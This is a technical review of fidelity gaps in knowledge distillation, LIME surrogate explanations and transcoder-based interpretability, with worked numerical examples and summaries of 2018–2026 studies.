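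Stanton and colleagues call optimisation a root cause, but their figures support this better for ResNet-20 than for ResNet-56. The ResNet-20 students disagreed with their teachers about as often on the transfer set as on test images, so nearly all of the gap was already present in training. The ResNet-56 student trained with 50,000 GAN-generated images disagreed on 5% of its transfer set but on more than 20% of test images, so most of its gap appeared only on new inputs. The repair that worked, starting the student from the teacher's weights, is also of little practical use because a smaller model can't start from those weights.

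### Does closer copying make a better student?

Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, found that copying helps most when the student has little data. They gave each distilled student a twin with the same architecture and the same images, but trained the twin on the true labels. Their test accuracies on CIFAR-100 were:

| Student's data, as a share of the teacher's | Trained on labels | Distilled |
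|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12.4% | 22.2% |
| 10% | 35.4% | 60.8% |
| 20% | 53.2% | 69.9% |
| 40% | 65.7% | 74.4% |
| 100% | 74.4% | 76.5% |

They also measured how much more often the distilled student agreed with the teacher than its twin did. This extra agreement correlated strongly with the student's extra accuracy. They therefore revise the conclusion of Stanton and colleagues, arguing that most of the benefit of distillation is associated with closer agreement, even though agreement never reaches 100%.

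Accurate models tend to agree even when neither copies the other. Anything that makes a weak student more accurate therefore tends to raise its agreement with a good teacher, so a correlation between agreement and accuracy doesn't prove that the student improved by imitating the teacher.

Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, seem to find the opposite. They distilled language models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and measured the rank correlation between each student's agreement with its teacher and its performance. In their related analyses, "performance" means improvement from distillation. The correlations ranged from −0.63 to −0.09 on six mathematics benchmarks, where only the two most negative were statistically significant, and from −0.32 to 0.21 on eight commonsense benchmarks, where none was. Students whose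 written reasoning more closely resembled the teacher's did not reliably perform better either.

Both results can be true because the two studies compare different things. Suppose distillation raises a small student's agreement from 40% to 60% and its accuracy by 15 points, while it raises a large student's agreement from 80% to 85% and its accuracy by 2 points. The large student ends with higher agreement but gains less accuracy, so final agreement correlates negatively with improvement. The change in agreement correlates positively with improvement, because the small student gained more of both. Lanzillotta and colleagues measured extra agreement relative to a twin, while Ramesh and colleagues pooled final agreement across students of very different sizes. Neither paper tests this explanation, but Ramesh and colleagues found that larger students gained much less on both kinds of test. A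 developer who wants to know whether copying helped should therefore compare the student with a twin trained without the teacher.

A student can also copy its teacher well and still fail because the teacher is wrong. In *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*, Hara and Hino (2026) analyse a mathematical model in which the true answer depends on a factor that the teacher cannot represent. They prove that increasing this factor's influence raises the student's error on the true task but does not change its training or its imitation error, so the distillation loss alone can't show that the teacher is at fault. They recommend tracking the difference between the two errors. If the imitation error is 0.01 and the true error is 0.20, the developer needs a better teacher. If they are 0.20 and 0.21, the student has not learned to imitate the teacher, which in their model happens because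 the student is too small.

### How errors compound in generated text

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. In the older, "off-policy" form of distillation, the student learns to continue text that the teacher wrote, but in use it has to continue its own. One bad token can produce a prefix (the text so far) unlike anything in the transfer set, which makes further bad tokens more likely. Researchers call this exposure bias, and *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation* (2026) traces it to the difference between the text used in training and the text the student encounters in use.

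Suppose the student has a 0.1% chance of going off course at each token and never recovers. In a text of 100 tokens, it has a 9.5% chance of going off course, and on average 4.9 tokens are off course. In a text of 200 tokens, the chance is 18.1% and the average is 18.8 tokens. Doubling the length almost quadruples the average because a longer text has more points where the student can go off course and more tokens that follow. For an error rate ε and a length L, the expected number of off-course tokens is roughly εL²/2 when εL is small.

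*Backtracking When It Strays* (2026) also derives a worst case that grows with L², for the total variation distance between the teacher's and the student's whole texts. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities the two models assign to any set of texts. But it can't exceed εL, so L² is a better description of the accumulated damage than of the distance. The damage can also grow more slowly than L². If the student in the example recovered after ten tokens, doubling the length would only about double the damage.

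### Training on the student's own text

On-policy distillation addresses exposure bias by using the student's own answers as the transfer set. The teacher computes its next-token probabilities after each prefix of an answer, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them. The student therefore receives feedback on the prefixes it actually produces (*Train Where the Quantized Model Goes*, 2026). *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of the Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 models all use the method. *DistillLens* (2026) reports better results from on-policy methods than from off-policy ones, but slower training.

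The benefit of training on the student's own text probably depends on the text's length. Ramesh and colleagues tested a method that mixes fixed text with the student's own, and on mathematics and common sense it did not differ significantly from the other methods on average. They limited sequences to 256 tokens, so errors had little text over which to compound.

The usual on-policy loss is KL(student‖teacher). As *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out, this penalises the student for writing text to which the teacher assigns low probability, but hardly penalises it for leaving out text the teacher would write. Suppose the teacher gives two continuations 50% each and the student gives them 99% and 1%. KL(teacher‖student) is then 1.61, and KL(student‖teacher) is 0.64. As the student's 1% shrinks towards zero, KL(teacher‖student) grows without limit, while KL(student‖teacher)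 rises only to about 0.69. The student can therefore have a moderate loss even if it never produces a continuation that the teacher produces half the time.

Many developers simplify the calculation further by looking only at the token that the student wrote. They raise its probability if the teacher gives it a higher probability than the student does, and lower it otherwise. *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) shows why this can fail. Suppose the student gives three tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.099 and 0.001, and the teacher strongly prefers the third. The student usually writes the first token, and the update lowers its probability. By the paper's formula for a small update to a single softmax, 99.5% of the probability taken from the first token goes to the second, and only 0.5% goes to the token the teacher prefers.

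In a real language model, all positions in a text share the same weights, so an update for one token also changes the probabilities of the others. Zhang and colleagues found that the probability of the student's token moved in the intended direction only about half the time, but almost every time when they updated only one position. In one batch, a single end-of-text token accounted for 32% of the total influence that 200 positions had on each other.

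Agreement can stay high while this kind of training goes wrong. Zhang and colleagues call it "spurious agreement" when a student writes long, repetitive answers but still closely matches the teacher's next-token probabilities. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student stuck in a loop. Once the text repeats itself, the teacher also predicts more repetition, so the two models agree. To avoid being misled by this agreement, a developer can also measure the gap on a fixed set of texts written by the teacher, as Zhang and colleagues do.

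On-policy distillation thus moves part of the mismatch to the teacher, which now receives prefixes that it would rarely write itself. Li and colleagues took student answers longer than 16,000 tokens, cut them off at various points and let the teacher finish them. The teacher's accuracy was 0.37 higher than the student's after 1,000 tokens of the student's text, but only 0.02 higher after 16,000. These were unusually long answers, and many may have been impossible to correct by then. But training also worked less well with long answers. The best students came from training on answers of up to 3,000 or 7,000 tokens, while training became unstable at 10,000 and 15,000. At 15,000, the instability began at the end of the answers and spread towards the beginning.

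Several fixes work at least partly. Li and colleagues first trained a student on 200,000 answers written by the teacher, then switched to on-policy distillation. This gave consistently better results than starting with on-policy distillation. Zhang and colleagues put the teacher first in the KL divergence wherever the student gives too little probability to the teacher's preferred tokens. Compared with the single-token method, this raised average accuracy by 1.4 to 2.5 points in mathematics and 2.9 to 3.4 points in programming.

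Fu and colleagues found that part of the problem was a mismatch in how the two models split text into tokens. The student may write a marker such as "<think>" in three pieces that the teacher would split differently, and the student then receives a penalty for a correct marker. They tested two repairs on five mathematics benchmarks. One ignores such special tokens, and the other compares the models on several of the teacher's most likely tokens instead of one. The average scores were:

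| | Special tokens included | Special tokens ignored |
|---|---|---|
| One token compared | 36.4 | 40.7 |
| Several tokens compared | 41.7 | 41.5 |

The original student scored 28.2 and the teacher 56.0. Separately, the two repairs raised the student's score by 4.3 and 5.3 points. Together they raised it by only 5.1, which is 4.5 less than the sum of the separate gains, so they seem to fix largely the same fault. The scores are also noisy. About three quarters of the gain from ignoring special tokens comes from one 30-problem competition, on which the student solved eight problems instead of three.

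### The capacity gap

Sometimes a better teacher produces a worse student, an effect known as the capacity gap. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, studied it with language models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. They fitted a formula for the student's loss on real text, which in simplified notation is

L_student = L_teacher + h · (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

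Here N is the number of parameters in the student, D is the number of tokens in the transfer set, and A, B, α, β and γ are fitted constants. The factor h grows as the teacher improves relative to what the student could achieve by ordinary training. A better teacher therefore lowers the first term and raises the second. Suppose three teachers have losses of 2.6, 2.4 and 2.2, and the second term is 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6 respectively. The students' losses are then 2.8, 2.7 and 2.8, so the middle teacher gives the best student.

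The formula predicted student losses to within about 1%. It doesn't divide the fidelity gap into parts, because both losses measure task risk. Busbridge and colleagues separately measured the KL divergence between teacher and student and found that it rose with the teacher's ability in every case. Up to a point, then, a better teacher produces a student that performs the task better but copies the teacher less faithfully.

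They also found that the teacher's size and training length affected the student only through the teacher's loss. The capacity gap is therefore a difference in what the two models can learn, and a difference in size is only one possible cause. Given enough data or computing power, ordinary training does at least as well as distillation. Ordinary training is also the better use of the same computing budget if a developer would have to train a teacher for a single student.

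Evidence for the capacity gap is mixed when transfer sets are smaller. Ramesh and colleagues got their best 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen student from a teacher with 7 billion parameters rather than 14 billion. Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, studied students that learn from a teacher's written reasoning. They repeated earlier experiments on the capacity gap and found that distillation had usually made the students worse, so those experiments had mostly compared how much different teachers harmed their students. They then chose tasks with more room for improvement and kept those on which distillation helped. A capacity gap appeared on 8 of 11 tasks when the teachers differed in size, but on only 2 of 10 when they differed in the length of their reasoning. When one teacher was much more accurate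 than the other, its students were as good or better, and any advantage came mainly from its larger number of correct examples. Most of these results come from single runs on small test sets, but a gap on 8 of 11 tasks is too frequent to ignore when choosing between a large and a small teacher.

A student's failure to improve with a larger teacher can look like a capacity gap but have another cause. Li and colleagues distilled a 1.5-billion-parameter student from two teachers. A 7-billion-parameter teacher from the student's own family brought no improvement. The other teacher was the student's size and slightly weaker than the 7-billion-parameter model, but had received extra training by reinforcement learning. With this teacher, the student closed more than 80% of the accuracy gap between them. Li and colleagues then used the reinforcement-trained model as the student. Its accuracy fell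 to about the same level whether the teacher was the original 1.5-billion-parameter model or the 7-billion-parameter one. They conclude that the larger teacher had nothing new to teach a student from the same family. If they are right, a larger student would not have fixed the first experiment.

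## Why does a LIME explanation differ from the model near the input it explains?

A LIME surrogate only has to match the original model near one input, whereas a distilled student has to match its teacher on every input. Even near that one input, the surrogate often doesn't match the model, because every step of LIME's procedure can add to the difference between them.

### The procedure, and where errors enter

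For text, LIME makes its samples by deleting words. Its procedure for tabular data is more involved, and *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes it in detail. Suppose f is a model that scores loan applicants and x is the applicant whose score needs explaining.

1. LIME divides the range of each feature, such as income, into bins. By default there are four, each holding a quarter of the training records.
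2. It creates n artificial applicants. For each feature it picks a bin at random, then draws a value within that bin from a normal distribution that matches the training data.
3. It runs f on every artificial applicant z.
4. It converts z into a list z′, with a 1 for each feature that falls in the same bin as x and a 0 for each feature that doesn't.
5. It gives z the weight π(z) = exp(−‖z − x‖²/2ν²), where ‖z − x‖ is the distance between the two applicants and ν is the kernel width. With a small ν, the weight falls quickly with distance.
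6. It fits the linear model g(z′) = β₀ + Σⱼ βⱼz′ⱼ, with at most K features, by minimising the same weighted squared error as for text plus a penalty on large coefficients.

The user reads the coefficients βⱼ as the explanation.

The bins discard information. If one bin covers incomes from 40,000 to 60,000, g treats an income of 41,000 the same as one of 59,000, even if f doesn't. The linear form can't represent interactions, such as a debt that matters only when income is low. Both cause approximation error. The sampling and the kernel width determine which inputs influence the fit, and these may differ from the inputs the user cares about, which causes distribution mismatch. With a small n, the coefficients vary between runs, which is estimation error.

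### Errors on a model that is already linear

Garreau and von Luxburg studied the easiest possible case, in which f is itself linear, and dropped the penalty and the limit on features. As n grows, each coefficient approaches a fixed value. Their formula for it can be rearranged as

βⱼ = aⱼ × (average of feature j inside x's bin − average outside it)

where aⱼ is the slope of f for that feature (its partial derivative) and both averages use the kernel weights. The coefficient is therefore proportional to the slope, and a feature that f ignores gets a coefficient of zero. With f(x) = 10x₁ − 10x₂, ten features and a kernel width of 1, LIME gave the first two features coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1 and the other eight roughly zero. It found the right features, but one looked almost three times as important as the other although their slopes are the same size. At a width of 0.53, the second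 feature disappeared from the explanation.

A feature disappears when its averages inside and outside the bin are equal. Suppose a feature has a slope of 10 and its training values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The explained input has the value 0.5, which lies in the bin from 0 to 0.67. The formula then gives:

| Kernel width | Average inside the bin | Average outside the bin | LIME's coefficient |
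|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 1.3 |
| 0.69 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.55 | −1.9 |

At the narrowest width, most of the weight outside the bin lies just above 0.67, so the average score is higher outside the bin than inside it, and the coefficient has the wrong sign. A user would conclude that raising this feature lowers the score, when doing so actually raises the score. This can happen only in bins with an edge on both sides, which are two of the four default bins.

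The surrogate's output also differs from the original's at the explained input. For a linear f, the surrogate's output there is the value of f at the average inside the bin. At a width of 1 that is 10 × 0.33 = 3.3, while the original gives 5. Quadrupling the number of samples roughly halves the random error but does not reduce this difference of 1.7. Garreau and von Luxburg conclude that the local error is in general bounded away from zero, and they expect worse results for more complicated models. The bins cause the error in the linear case, because a linear surrogate that used the raw feature values would match f exactly.

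### Samples that are too far away or too close

In *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018) tested LIME on points that form two interlocking crescents. The original classifier's boundary between the crescents curves, so its slope varies from place to place. Yet LIME's linear boundaries for three widely separated points had similar slopes, which followed the overall shape of the data. The researchers also measured LIME's fidelity inside circles around each point and found it significantly worse in small circles than in large ones.

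They attribute this to the sampling. LIME draws from the whole dataset and relies on the weights to make the fit local, so features that matter everywhere can hide those that matter only near x. They compared two repairs. The first tunes the kernel width for each dataset. The second searches outwards from x for the nearest input that the original puts in the other class, then draws all samples around that point. They measured fidelity by AUC, the probability that the surrogate ranks a random member of one class above a random member of the other. Within a radius of 5% of the distance to the farthest record, the averages were:

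| Dataset | LIME | Tuned kernel width | Sampling at the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit default | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| News popularity | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis matches | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

Tuning the kernel width changed the AUC by at most 0.03, while moving the samples raised it by 0.10 to 0.18. For these models, sample location therefore caused much more of the gap than kernel width did. But AUC depends only on how the surrogate ranks inputs, so a high AUC doesn't show that its probabilities are close to the original model's.

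A very narrow kernel can instead make the surrogate a constant. In *S-LIME*, Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) used LIME with a kernel width of 0.1 to explain a wine classifier, and every coefficient was zero. In their version of the kernel, a sample at a distance of 0.5 has a weight of exp(−25), about 10⁻¹¹, while x itself has a weight of 1. Effectively, only x counts in the fit, and a constant fits a single point perfectly.

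S-LIME, a proposed fix for LIME, draws samples at distances that shrink with the kernel width and weights them equally. For an image, it fades patches slightly instead of removing them. As the width approaches zero, the coefficients approach the slopes of the model f at the input, provided those slopes exist. On a logistic regression trained on COMPAS, a dataset about criminal reoffending, S-LIME recovered all of the features that mattered most to the model, while LIME recovered 52%. This is stronger evidence for S-LIME than its higher R-squared scores in the same paper, because each method's R-squared was measured at its own best width, so the scores cover different neighbourhoods.

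S-LIME doesn't work for text, because words can't be partly removed. It also fails on decision trees, whose output is flat almost everywhere and jumps at a few thresholds. The slopes close to x are zero, so an all-zero explanation is faithful but useless. Even for smooth models, the best width depends on the input. For three inputs to the same deep network, fidelity peaked at widths of 0.0001, 0.003 and 0.02.

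### The target-model skill score

Raw error can make an explanation look better than it is. If f only varies between 0.49 and 0.51 near x, a surrogate that always outputs 0.5 has a tiny error but explains nothing. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, borrows a remedy from weather forecasting, where a skill score compares a forecast with a simple reference. For a surrogate g and a reference predictor r,

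TMS(g; r) = 1 − D(g, f) / D(r, f)

where D is the mean squared difference from the original's probabilities on a stated set of inputs. If the surrogate's error is 0.05 and the reference's is 0.20, the skill is 0.75. A score of 1 means a perfect match, 0 means no improvement on the reference, and a negative score means that the reference is better. R-squared is the special case in which the reference is the average of f on the test inputs.

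Burger trained a neural network on 2,000 points forming two crescents, then chose 50 points where it was almost undecided between the classes. Around each point he drew 3,000 samples to fit a logistic surrogate and another 4,500 to test it. The reference always predicted the network's average probability on the fitting samples. The results by distance from the explained point were:

| Distance | Share of test samples | Squared error | Skill |
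|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | 4.3% | 0.109 | 0.26 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 17.4% | 0.084 | 0.58 |
| Above 0.7 | 78.3% | 0.044 | 0.79 |
| All | 100% | 0.054 | 0.74 |

The overall skill of 0.74 mostly reflects places far from the point being explained. At the explained points, the surrogate's probability differed from the network's by 0.19 on average. Fitting the surrogate to the network's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no decisions made almost no difference, so the error was not caused by information lost in those decisions.

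Burger chose points on the network's decision boundary, where the network is hardest for a simple surrogate to approximate, so the gap may be smaller for a typical input. More features would make the sampling problem worse. With the same random perturbations in ten dimensions, only about 1.5 samples in a billion would fall within 0.3 of the input.

Burger treats fidelity as one of three diagnostics and advises against merging them into one score. The second is whether the samples are valid inputs. He tested this on five numerical features from the Adult dataset of US census records. Adding independent random noise to real records produced impossible samples 72.9% of the time, mostly with negative capital gains or losses. Most people have zero for both, so noise makes each one negative half the time and at least one negative three-quarters of the time. Noise that preserved the correlations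 between features did no better, at 73.2%. Resampling from the 150 most similar real records produced no impossible samples.

Noise that preserves the correlations between features does produce fewer unlikely combinations. In a breast cancer dataset, the radius and perimeter of a cell nucleus are almost perfectly correlated. Independent noise produced unusual pairs of these values 66.4% of the time, while correlated noise did so 11.7% of the time. Because LIME queries f on inputs unlike real data, someone can also make the explanation misleading by building a model that behaves differently on such inputs.

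The third diagnostic is how much the explanation changes when the sampling changes. Burger explained a random forest's predictions for 250 people in the Adult data, using six features. He kept LIME's weighting and fitting the same but varied the samples, then tested each surrogate on the 50 most similar people he had held out:

| Source of the samples | Squared error on similar people | Error at the explained person | Top feature changed | Unusual samples |
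|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar real records | 0.0064 | 0.043 | – | 4.2% |
| The same, drawn again | 0.0064 | 0.044 | 8.0% | 4.2% |
| Numerical columns shuffled | 0.0064 | 0.034 | 16.4% | 4.4% |
| Categorical columns shuffled | 0.0066 | 0.034 | 17.6% | 4.8% |
| All columns shuffled | 0.0066 | 0.034 | 20.4% | 4.8% |
| LIME's own sampler | 0.0172 | 0.089 | 90.0% | 35.9% |

"Top feature changed" is the share of people whose most important feature differed from the one in the first row. Drawing the same kind of sample again changed the top feature for 8% of people, purely because of estimation error. Shuffling the columns, which breaks the links between features, changed it for up to 20% but barely changed the error on similar people. Fidelity therefore can't be used to choose between explanations that fit equally well.

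LIME's own sampler did worse in every column, but Burger warns that it differs from the other samplers in several ways at once, including how far from the input it samples and whether it preserves the links between features. The test also favours the other samplers, because both they and the test used similar people. Burger calculated the skill score only for the crescents, so the Adult results don't show whether LIME's surrogate predicted better than a constant.

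### Explanations that miss the prediction itself

If g gives the wrong output for x, its coefficients explain a prediction that f never made. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) therefore require a linear explanation to be "anchored", meaning that its output at x equals f(x) exactly. In their setting every feature is +1 or −1, and an explanation is a list of weights w of which at most k, the budget, are not zero. They distinguish two errors:

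fidelity error F = average of ¼(w·z − f(z))² over all neighbours z

relevance error R = average of ¼(f(z) − f(x))² over the neighbours for which w·z = w·x

Relevance error measures how differently f treats inputs that the explanation treats the same as x. Suppose a bank's model approves an applicant, and the explanation cites high income and low debt. If the model refuses 2% of the other applicants with high income and low debt, the relevance error is 0.02.

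Computing the relevance error exactly is intractable for neural networks, but for an anchored explanation the fidelity error limits it:

R ≤ (1 + e^(−σ))^k · F

Here σ controls how close the neighbours are to x. At σ = 1, each feature of a neighbour has a 73% chance of keeping its value from x. With a budget of five, all the features in the explanation keep their values in at least 21% of neighbours. An anchored explanation outputs f(x) for these neighbours, so its two errors are identical. These neighbours make up at least 21% of the average in F, so R can be at most 1/0.21, or 4.8, times F. This argument doesn't apply to an explanation that isn't anchored, because it outputs some other number for these neighbours.

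Koriche and colleagues compared LIME with two anchored methods on neural networks trained on 16 datasets, using ten inputs from each. LIME missed the network's prediction at the explained input in all 160 cases. On one dataset the average miss was 0.78, on a scale where the two classes are −1 and +1. LIME still had a lower fidelity error than the best anchored explanation on several datasets, and its advantage was largest where its misses were largest. On relevance, LIME was worse on 15 datasets and tied on the other. Its relevance error was typically 1.3 times that of the exact anchored method, and on a dataset of credit applications it was six times as high (0.043 against 0.007).

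Increasing the feature budget k didn't help LIME. As k rose from 1 to 8 on four datasets, the anchored methods steadily improved, but LIME stayed worse at every budget. On COMPAS with eight features, its relevance error was about four times that of the exact method. The anchored methods also did better with 100 samples than LIME did with 100,000, so more data didn't help either. Extra features let g fit the neighbourhood more closely on average, and extra samples make the estimate of that average more precise, but neither makes x itself count for more. On the Adult data, with 42 features and σ = 1, a random neighbour is identical to x only about twice in a million draws.

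To reduce the relevance error, the requirement that LIME's explanation match f(x) has to apply during the fit, where it can affect the choice of features. Adding a constant after the fit would also make the explanation match f(x), but the relevance error would stay the same, because the constant is the same for every neighbour and wouldn't change which neighbours satisfy w·z = w·x.

The experiment doesn't prove that the missing anchor caused all of LIME's extra error. LIME also selects features by an approximate method, and in 56 of the 160 cases it had a higher fidelity error than the best anchored explanation, even though it could choose from more explanations. A comparison with an exact method that isn't anchored would separate the two causes.

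### Do richer surrogates close the gap?

In experiments reported in *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025), changing how LIME samples reduced its error more than replacing its linear surrogate did. The paper compares LIME with LEMON, an earlier method that draws samples directly from a ball around x but still fits a linear surrogate. It also proposes HF-LIME, which uses the same sampling as LEMON but fits a piecewise linear model whose slopes can change at chosen thresholds. On average, LEMON's error was 47% lower than LIME's, and HF-LIME's was 65% lower than LIME's.

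On average, then, the sampling accounts for more of the gap than the linear form. But Shrestha and colleagues always changed the sampling first, and the order of repairs can affect how much each one appears to contribute. The average also hides large differences. For neural networks, some of the errors were:

| Dataset and kernel width | LIME | LEMON | HF-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine, 0.1 | 0.064 | 0.007 | 0.008 |
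| Wine, 0.5 | 0.219 | 0.142 | 0.051 |
| Diabetes, 0.1 | 0.018 | 0.015 | 0.001 |

The new sampling accounts for all of the improvement in the first row, while the nonlinear surrogate accounts for nearly all of it in the third, so a developer has to test both fixes on their own model. The test samples came from the same kind of ball that LEMON and HF-LIME use for fitting, which puts LIME at a disadvantage.

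HF-LIME's better score also doesn't guarantee that the explanation the user reads is accurate. Its surrogate is a sum of terms such as 3 × max(0, income − 50), with income in thousands. To get each feature's importance, HF-LIME combines the coefficients of all the terms that contain that feature. For an applicant with an income of 30, this term is zero and stays zero if income rises slightly, yet it still contributes its coefficient of 3. So the list of importances may be wrong near x even when the surrogate matches f closely. Reporting the surrogate's slopes at x would avoid this.

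In *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026) fit a decision tree to LIME's samples and convert it into a small neural network. The conversion makes the tree's sharp thresholds gradual, and further training brings the network's output closer to f. They report consistently higher fidelity than with LIME's usual surrogates. However, they measure fidelity by R-squared on perturbed samples around x, so a better fit doesn't show that those samples were the right ones to use. Gradual thresholds also make the tree harder to read, because an input no longer follows a single path through it.

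Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the samples, also enlarges the class of surrogates without changing where the samples come from. A fair test of any of these methods would use a fixed set of inputs close to x and check the coefficients or rules that the user sees. A richer surrogate that improves only the average score over a wide neighbourhood does not fix the explanation.

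### Gaps between groups of people

Average fidelity can hide differences between groups of people, just as it can hide differences between points near the input and points farther away. If a surrogate agrees with the original model for 95% of people in a large group but only 70% of those in a small group that makes up 5% of the data, its average fidelity is still almost 94%.

In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested whether LIME's surrogates match the original model less often for some groups of people than for others. They used four datasets, on income, law school, intensive care and reoffending, and checked whether the surrogate gave the same decision as the original for each person. Overall agreement was above 85% in every case, but agreement for the worst-served group was between 0.1 and 21.4 percentage points below the average.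 The largest gap was for a neural network that predicted whether law students of five racial groups would pass the bar exam. For logistic regression, which a linear surrogate can match more easily, no gap exceeded 2 points.

Explanations can be least faithful for the majority group. For a neural network on the Adult data, fidelity differed by 20.6 points between men and women, and the sex with lower fidelity was 6.9 points below average. Men make up about two thirds of the dataset, so these figures imply that fidelity was lower for men.

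Using fewer features makes explanations easier to read, but it widened the gaps. Balagopalan and colleagues also tried fitting LIME's surrogate twice, giving more weight the second time to samples the first fit got wrong. For neural networks, this narrowed the gaps on three of the four datasets but didn't close them.

SHAP, another popular method of local explanation, had no gaps when it used every feature, because by construction its output at the explained input always equals the original model's. This result doesn't show how well SHAP describes the model's behaviour around that input for any group.

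A surrogate can hide a model's unfairness even when its fidelity is equal across groups. Suppose a model approves 60% of men and 40% of women, and a surrogate reverses just enough decisions to approve 50% of each. The surrogate matches the model's decisions for 90% of men and 90% of women, but the gap in approval rates disappears. The average signed error does differ between the groups, because the surrogate's approval rate is 10 points too low for men and 10 points too high for women. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that the difference between these two errors always equals the amount by which the surrogate misstates the gap in approval rates, which is 20 points here.

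## What does reconstruction error reveal about a transcoder, and what does it leave out?

LIME can only query the original model from outside. The developer of a transcoder can record what every MLP layer outputs and compare it with the transcoder's version, layer by layer and token by token. This reconstruction error is easy to measure, and training directly minimises it. For the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) of Ameisen and colleagues, the loss on one token is

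L = Σₗ ‖ŷₗ − yₗ‖² + λ Σᵢ tanh(c · wᵢ · aᵢ)

Here yₗ is the true output of the MLP in layer l, ŷₗ is the CLT's reconstruction of it, aᵢ is the strength of feature i, and wᵢ is the length of that feature's output vectors, taken together. The developer chooses λ and c. Because tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1, the second sum roughly counts the active features. Increasing λ reduces the number of features a person has to read but increases the reconstruction error.

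The developer therefore accepted part of the error to keep the number of active features low, and a reconstruction score means little without that number. The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5% with 88 active features per token. The largest one for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much more capable model, had an error of 21.7% with 235. Neither error measures how much the final prediction changes, because the loss doesn't include the prediction.

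### One transcoder, three models

To find out what the errors do to the prediction, a researcher has to put the reconstructions into the language model. There are three ways to do this, and they produce three different models:

| Model | MLPs replaced | Errors added back | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-layer replacement | One | No | Runs as usual |
| Full replacement model | All | No | Runs as usual |
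| Local replacement model | All | Yes, for one prompt | Fixed at the original's values for that prompt |

Replacing a single layer is the mildest test, because the transcoder receives the same input as the MLP it replaces. Dunefsky and colleagues measured their replacement error this way. Ameisen and colleagues tested a full replacement model, where errors can compound from layer to layer. Its top token matched the original model's in 50% of their fairly hard test cases, although the average reconstruction error was 11.5%.

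The local replacement model always matches the original model on the prompt it is built for, because the researcher computes what the transcoder missed at each layer and token and adds it back as a constant. The researcher also fixes the attention patterns and the denominators that the model uses to rescale its activations. Suppose an MLP outputs 10 and the transcoder outputs 7, so the constant is 3. If a change to the input then raises the MLP's output to 12 and the transcoder's to 8, the local model gives 11 instead of 12, because the constant stays at 3. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere.

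The local model would reproduce the original's prediction on that prompt even if the transcoder always output zero, because the constants would then contain the entire output of every MLP. Agreement between the two models is therefore no evidence about the quality of the transcoder.

To interpret a fidelity figure for a "replacement model", a reader therefore needs to know whether the test added the transcoders' errors back. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports 98.7% top-1 fidelity for a replacement model of Qwen-3 0.6B, which was used to study how AI agents store and retrieve facts. If the test left the errors out, this is an impressive result for the transcoders. If it added them back, the figure should be close to 100% however accurate the transcoders are. Fidelity also depends on the inputs. The paper's prompts have a rigid format that ends just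 before the answer, so 98.7% and 50% would not be comparable even for the same kind of model.

### Error nodes

Researchers accept the local model's artificial agreement with the original because it lets them draw an attribution graph, a diagram of how one prompt led to one prediction. The graph has nodes for the prompt tokens, the active features, the possible output tokens and the reconstruction errors. When attention and rescaling are fixed, each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier nodes, and each contribution becomes an edge. A feature might receive 2 from a token, 2 from an earlier feature and 1 from an error node, for a total of 5.

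An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so the graph shows what it contributes to later features but not where its value came from.

Error nodes show where an explanation stops. Without them, a researcher could draw a graph from the features alone and never notice that the features account for only half of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues give an example in which Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses a request, written in scrambled letters, for malware. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal back to its origin, and anyone looking at the graph can see that the explanation is incomplete.

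On the less favourable reading, error nodes make a partial explanation add up exactly to the right output, so a reader may credit the features with accuracy that comes from these constants. The risk grows when researchers simplify a graph for publication, since they usually show the features with a clear meaning and leave out the rest. Both readings seem correct to me, and which one applies depends on whether the researcher reports how much of the prediction passes through the error nodes.

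### Completeness and replacement scores

Ameisen and colleagues measure this with two scores. They take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. If A is the resulting table of edges, the influence of each node on each other node, over paths of every length, is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) gives compact definitions of the scores. Completeness is the share of each node's input that comes from features or tokens instead of errors, averaged over nodes with more weight for those that influence the output more. Replacement is the share of paths from the prompt to the output that run entirely through features.

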